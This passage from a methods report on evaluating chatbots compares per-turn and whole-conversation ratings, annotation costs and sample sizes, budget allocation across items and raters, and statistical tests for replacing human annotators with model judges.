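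Annotators can make more errors in long conversations when they must find and remember details. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), four annotators identified users' preferences in 288 multi-turn conversations. They took an average of 4.08 hours and were right 73% of the time, compared with 2.92 hours and 84% when they used a condensed format. They weren't rating chatbots, but a rater checking whether a chatbot has contradicted itself has to search a conversation in much the same way.

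Whole-conversation ratings can also give noisier results for the same amount of work, even if each rating is just as reliable, because a conversation takes time to read or hold and may yield only one score.

Extra turns are most useful when the quality of a reply depends on what came before. A single-turn test can't show whether a chatbot will forget Dana's dairy-free guest or misunderstand "your second example". Per-turn choices suit faults that are obvious as soon as they appear, like the Reddit model's irrelevant replies. Whole-conversation ratings suit patterns that no single reply reveals, such as repetition, and tests of how a chatbot deals with its own earlier mistakes.

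If users mostly ask self-contained questions, single-turn ratings are likely to give a more precise comparison for the same effort. But these ratings could still rank the chatbots wrongly for users who have long conversations.

### How far the old results apply

The chatbots in Smith's study predate ChatGPT, and those in the studies by Liu and Ma were also much weaker than current ones. The 93% win rate came from a comparison with a model that often failed to follow a simple conversation. Two leading chatbots today would rarely differ so obviously, so their results might be closer to those for the size pair, where no method found a large difference. Conversations of six short exchanges that begin with "Hi!" are also very different from long sessions of debugging code.

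Differences can still emerge over several turns with newer models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), a model judge's ratings of language models' replies fell as conversations went on, while its ratings of human-written replies stayed stable. This is weaker evidence than human ratings would be, because the correlation between model judges' ratings and people's ratings ranged from slightly negative to 0.84.

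The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a wider shift towards model judges in multi-turn evaluation and warns that their reliability can change during a conversation. Advice about human ratings has changed little since 2022. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) notes that pairwise judgements of whole dialogues can reveal differences that emerge over several turns, but that no method is reliable in every case.

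Counting which chatbot wins the majority of turns should still exaggerate a lead, and ratings from the same conversation should still overlap, because neither problem depends on how good the chatbots are. The hours and win rates probably won't carry over, and developers can't assume that per-turn choices will still expose the most important faults.

Researchers could run a new comparison without assuming a winner by planting a known fault. For example, they could make one copy of a current chatbot forget the user's dietary restrictions after three turns, then measure how many hours each method takes to detect the difference. They should also compare two identical copies, because any method that regularly produces a winner between them is measuring something other than quality.

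## What ratings cost and how to spend a budget

To compare rating methods by hours of work, a developer needs a price for those hours. Pay is only part of it, because researchers also spend money on screening and on work that they later discard. The cost of one usable judgement is roughly

c = w t / s + F / n,

where w is hourly pay, t is the time per judgement in hours, s is the share of judgements that researchers keep, F is fixed costs such as screening, and n is the number of usable judgements.

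### The price of one judgement

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for about half an hour's work, or about $7 each. The 87 people whose answers the researchers kept gave 821 usable judgements, so each judgement cost about $0.74 and took about 3.2 minutes. That time includes building a profile from their ChatGPT history and describing recent events. The $0.74 excludes platform fees and payments to people whose answers the researchers discarded completely. If all 151 discarded judgements came from such people and also cost $0.74 each, the cost per usable judgement rises to about $0.88.

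Screening raters takes up a larger share of the budget in small studies. AlpacaFarm gave 34 candidates a 25-question test, for a total of 850 answers. Paying for those answers at the normal rate would add 8.5% to the cost of a study with 10,000 judgements, but would more than double the cost of one with 780.

Long replies are much more expensive to judge. Feng and colleagues estimated what it would cost for human experts to repeat all of SAGE's consistency checks on one dataset. The checks require 19,500 judgements, because there are 650 questions with 15 pairs of answers each, and every pair is judged in two orders. On the hard set, each judgement involves an average of 1,911 tokens. They took a price of $0.0022 per token and a speed of 260 tokens a minute from earlier papers.

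| | One judgement | 19,500 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost | $4.20 | $81,981 |
| Human working time | 7.35 minutes | 2,389 hours |
| Cost of a cheap model | Less than $0.0004 | Less than $7 |

Feng and colleagues convert the 2,389 hours to 100 days, which is right only if one person works 24 hours a day. At eight hours a day, one person would need about 300 working days, and twenty people would need about 15.

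The dollar figure is also uncertain. The two rates together imply pay of about $34 an hour, and at the memory study's $14 the total would be about $33,000. But 260 tokens is roughly 195 English words, so the assumed speed gives raters time to read the text once and little time to think. The graduate students in the same paper took 10.4 minutes per hard pair, which would raise the total to about $116,000 at $34 an hour.

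None of this makes human ratings as cheap as the model's. Even a model that charged twenty times as much per token would cost only about $112 for the input text. But few evaluations need 19,500 human judgements. SAGE needs that many because it tests judges' consistency, while a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can use a sample.

Current hourly rates for experts are hard to establish because many papers don't report pay. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers. Most task descriptions included the recruitment method (90.4%) and the number of items labelled (86.0%), but papers often omitted pay.

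In their own recent project, twelve academics, from master's students to professors, recorded 26 details about each of 72 annotation tasks, with at least two people working independently on each paper. The researchers estimate that this cost €6,300 in staff time, or about €88 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro then extracted the same details for all 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 per task. These prices are only a rough guide to the cost of rating chatbots, because finding facts in a paper is a different job from judging a chatbot.

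### Why long conversations cost more

Suppose a conversation has six turns, each with 200 tokens of user message and reply. Someone who reads it once reads 1,200 tokens. But if a different annotator judges each reply, the first reads 200 tokens, the second 400, and so on up to 1,200 for the sixth. Together they read 4,200 tokens. For T turns of L tokens, the totals are

one reader: L T; a fresh annotator at every turn: L T (T + 1) / 2.

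If annotators read 260 tokens a minute and earn $14 an hour, the six-turn conversation costs about $1.08 to rate with one annotator and $3.77 with a different annotator for each turn. A 20-turn conversation costs $3.59 with one annotator and $37.69 with 20. Researchers can save money by showing annotators only part of the history, but Siro and colleagues found that this changes the ratings.

Ratings from the same conversation partly repeat the same information, so the method with the lowest reading cost doesn't always give the most information for the money. The table below uses invented correlations between ratings of different turns, 0.3 if the same person gives both ratings and 0.1 if different people do.

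| Method | Tokens read | Equivalent independent ratings | Tokens per independent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate single-turn ratings | 1,200 | 6.0 | 200 |
| One annotator rates all six turns | 1,200 | 2.4 | 500 |
| A fresh annotator rates each turn | 4,200 | 4.0 | 1,050 |
| One whole-conversation rating | 1,200 | 1.0 | 1,200 |

The last column treats every independent rating as equally informative, which undervalues whole-conversation ratings. A judgement based on six replies may be less noisy than one based on a single reply, and it can reflect faults that don't show up in a single turn. The comparison also leaves out the time spent holding the conversation. Smith and colleagues included that time and found that pairwise per-turn and whole-conversation ratings took almost the same number of hours.

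### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose chatbot A would win 55% of comparisons with chatbot B if a developer could ask everyone about everything. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this lead (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the chatbots are equally good. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.55, n is about 780.

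| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $0.74 each | Cost at $4.20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $3,600 | $20,600 |
| 55% | 780 | $580 | $3,300 |
| 60% | 194 | $140 | $810 |
| 70% | 47 | $35 | $200 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many ratings. If 20% of comparisons end in ties and the developer leaves them out, it needs 975 comparisons to get 780 choices. If each conversation supplies six choices with a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs about 1,950 choices from 325 conversations to match 780 independent ones.

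Testing ten chatbots that are close in strength takes roughly 7,000 comparisons if the ratings are analyzed with the Bradley–Terry model. Testing each of the 45 pairs separately would take 780 comparisons per pair, or 35,100 in total. With the model, about 156 per pair give the same precision because it also uses indirect comparisons.

The same arithmetic shows how much more a careful annotator is worth. If annotators pick the better reply with probability p, random errors multiply a chatbot's measured lead by 2p − 1, and the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 / (2p − 1)². One judgement from someone who is right 80% of the time therefore provides as much information as 2.25 judgements from people who are right 70% of the time. If they all work at the same speed and the less accurate annotators earn $14 an hour, the more accurate one is worth up to $31.50 an hour. This assumes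 that both groups want the same things from a chatbot, which experts and crowdworkers don't always do.

### More items or more annotators per item

With 1,000 judgements to spend, a developer could have one person judge each of 1,000 items or five people judge each of 200. Let σ_b² be the variance between items, because A does better on some prompts than others, and let σ_w² be the variance between annotators who judge the same item. With N items and K annotators per item, the variance of the average is

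σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N K).

For a fixed total of B = N K judgements, this equals (K σ_b² + σ_w²) / B, which is smallest when K is 1. Adding annotators per item reduces only the second kind of variance, while adding items reduces both.

Suppose the variance between items (σ_b²) is 0.07 and the variance within items (σ_w²) is 0.18. One judgement on each of 1,000 items gives a win rate with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Five judgements on each of 200 items give a margin of about 4.5 points for the same money. At five judgements per item, the developer would need roughly 2,120 judgements to reduce the margin to 3.1 points.

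The answer changes when a new item costs money. If creating an item costs c_i and each judgement costs c_r, the best number of annotators per item is

K = √((c_i / c_r) × (σ_w² / σ_b²)).

Finch and colleagues' estimates imply that holding a conversation costs about $2.69 and that reading and scoring it costs about $0.94. If differences between conversations account for 30% of the variation in single scores, as they did for satisfaction in the film study, the most economical number of readers per conversation, K, is about 2.6. Using three readers per conversation would then cost about 19% less than using one, for the same precision. For single replies to existing prompts, new items cost almost nothing, so one annotator per item is usually best.

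Results from real annotations agree with this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), researchers predicted how a panel would label emotions and dialogue. Spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better at all 15 budgets they tried, and significantly better at 14. A second extra label for the same item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first extra label.

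Some simulations seem to support the opposite conclusion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 could give more repeatable results for the same budget. However, they simulated models meant to reproduce human scores and measured how far each model's average score for an item was from the human average, rather than estimating win rates. Errors in the human average don't cancel out in this distance, because an error in either direction can make a good model look bad. More annotators per item reduce those errors.

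Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In each run, model A drew its answers from the same distribution as people, while model B drew from a version of that distribution that was 30% noise. They looked for the smallest number of human ratings that would reliably show A to be better. They scored each model either by how often it agreed with the most common human label (accuracy) or by how closely its answers matched the full spread of human answers.

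| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Full spread: total ratings | Full spread: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item were best for accuracy on four of the five datasets. The best designs for the full spread used only six to eight items on four datasets and one item on the other, based on dividing the total ratings by the raters per item.

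One item isn't enough to evaluate a real chatbot, because chatbots have different strengths and one prompt would show very little about how they perform on others. A single item works in the simulation because model B is noisier than model A on every item, so any item will reveal the difference. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number for the full spread fell to between one and eight. They haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

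Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That is reasonable advice for describing the range of opinion about particular items, but for estimating a win rate between two chatbots, the same budget is better spent on more prompts.

A developer also needs enough different people. If five annotators make all 780 judgements, their personal tastes affect the result however many items they see. Suppose annotators' long-run rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five people, that adds a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 from 780 independent votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a related effect in simulations, where accounting for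 how raters behaved across items increased the budget needed and raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments.

One judgement per item leaves no way to measure agreement, so part of the budget should go on repeats. At $4.20 each, $5,000 buys about 1,190 judgements. If a developer uses 100 of them for second opinions and another 100 to have annotators repeat their own ratings, 990 remain for new items. This raises the smallest win rate the study can reliably detect only from about 54.1% to 54.4%.

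### The alternative annotator test

Model judges cost so little that a developer will want to know whether one could replace some of these people. A high correlation with human ratings doesn't settle this, because it's unclear how high it has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a comparison with individual annotators instead. It has six steps:

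1. At least three people independently label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and calculates, for each item, what share of the others gave the same label as the model and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
3. The model gets a point for each item on which it matches the others at least as well as that person does. The person gets a point for matching them at least as well as the model. Both score when they are level.
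4. The researcher divides each total by the number of items and tests whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because more expensive people justify a larger loss.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people in this way.

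Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the others better than the first annotator on 20, equally well on 55 and worse on 25. The model's rate is 0.75 and the annotator's is 0.80. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is the annotator's lead (0.05), s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences (0.67) and n is 100. If the annotator is a crowdworker, t is −0.74 and the model doesn't win (p ≈ 0.23). If the annotator is an expert, t is −2.23 and the model does win before the correction in step 5 (p ≈ 0.014). The labels are identical in both cases, so the verdict depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up to save money.

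Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight datasets with a basic prompt, and on a ninth when the prompt included examples. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbot conversations. GPT-4o did at least as well there as a randomly chosen expert 77% of the time, but it didn't beat any of the three experts. This may be partly because each MT-Bench item had only about two annotators, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with.

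The test requires annotators who each label many of the same items, and most preference datasets don't have them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

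In November 2026, Omar and colleagues reported results for 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%) with one standard prompt and in 95 (47.3%) with the best of up to five prompts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each extra prompt gave a model another chance to pass on the same items. On MultiPref, alpha among the human raters was 0.28. Replacing one of three people with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. No model passed on a persuasiveness dataset, where replacing a person with a model lowered alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18.

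Passing either test supports replacing one annotator in a group. It doesn't show that one model can replace the whole group, because a model's biases affect every label it gives. Using a single model for an entire evaluation is like hiring one person to judge all 780 comparisons. If three people label 100 items for the test, their 300 judgements cost $1,260 at $4.20 each. That is more than a third of the cost of a human evaluation able to detect a 55% win rate, so the test is worth paying for mainly if the developer will use the model judge many times.

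### Why human disagreement limits the check

Suppose two people agree 65% of the time and every pair of replies is equally contested. A model that always picks the more popular reply will match a randomly chosen person about 77% of the time, and one that picks the unpopular reply in one pair out of ten will match 72%. If people agree only 55% of the time, the two models match 66% and 63%, and this smaller gap takes roughly three times as many items to detect. At 50% agreement, both models would match half the time, so no number of items could tell them apart.

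When annotators are inconsistent, the two tests err in opposite directions. The alternative annotator test rarely yields enough evidence to pass even a good model. AltRA-Test permits a larger loss as human disagreement grows, so a useless model can pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass AltRA-Test when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using AltRA-Test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold.

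Disagreement between models can help a developer find difficult items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the studies with higher human agreement, two randomly drawn model answers differed 7.5% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous and 25% of the time where they were split. The figures were similar in the other studies (8.5% and 23.9%). For one study, the researchers rewrote the instructions, and agreement among the students, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

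These tasks had written coding rules, whereas a preference question often has none, so clearer instructions may help less with chatbots. Sending people only the items that models disagree on would also distort a win rate, because those items aren't typical. And if all the models share a bias, they will agree on the wrong answer. For both reasons, a developer still needs people to judge a random sample.

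### Combining human and model ratings

A random sample of human ratings can correct a model judge's bias. Suppose a model prefers A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People judge 500 of these, chosen at random, and prefer A in 52%, while the model prefers A in 59% of the same 500. A prediction-powered estimate is

human rate in sample + λ × (model rate overall − model rate in sample).

With λ = 1, this gives 52 + (60 − 59) = 53%. The model's seven-point bias in favour of A cancels out, and its ratings of the other 9,500 comparisons only adjust for the sample being slightly unusual. Nakamura and colleagues use a correction of this kind, based on 2023 work by Angelopoulos and colleagues, to estimate how many texts are ambiguous.

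Giving the model full weight can make the estimate worse. If the model matches people 70% of the time, the differences between its answers and theirs vary more than the human answers do, so the developer would do better to ignore the model. A smaller λ avoids this. When people and the model each choose A about half the time, the best λ is the correlation between their answers, r, which is twice their agreement rate minus 1. With practically unlimited model ratings, the share of human ratings saved is r².

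| Model matches a human rating | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

In the memory study, a model judge that had access to participants' memories matched 59.6% of their strong preferences, so it would have saved only about 4%. It also chose replies that used those memories much more often than the participants did. Without a correction, a developer relying on it would have overestimated how much people like personalised replies.

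Better models can raise the saving only so far, because even a model that predicted the exact split of opinion on every pair couldn't predict which annotator would answer. The most it could save is the share of variation in human ratings that comes from differences between items. For balanced answers, this is roughly the annotators' chance-corrected agreement. On MultiPref, where alpha is 0.28, the limit is about 28% of the human ratings. On a narrow question like EUDAIMONIA's about specified violations, where kappa was 0.76, it could be as much as three quarters.
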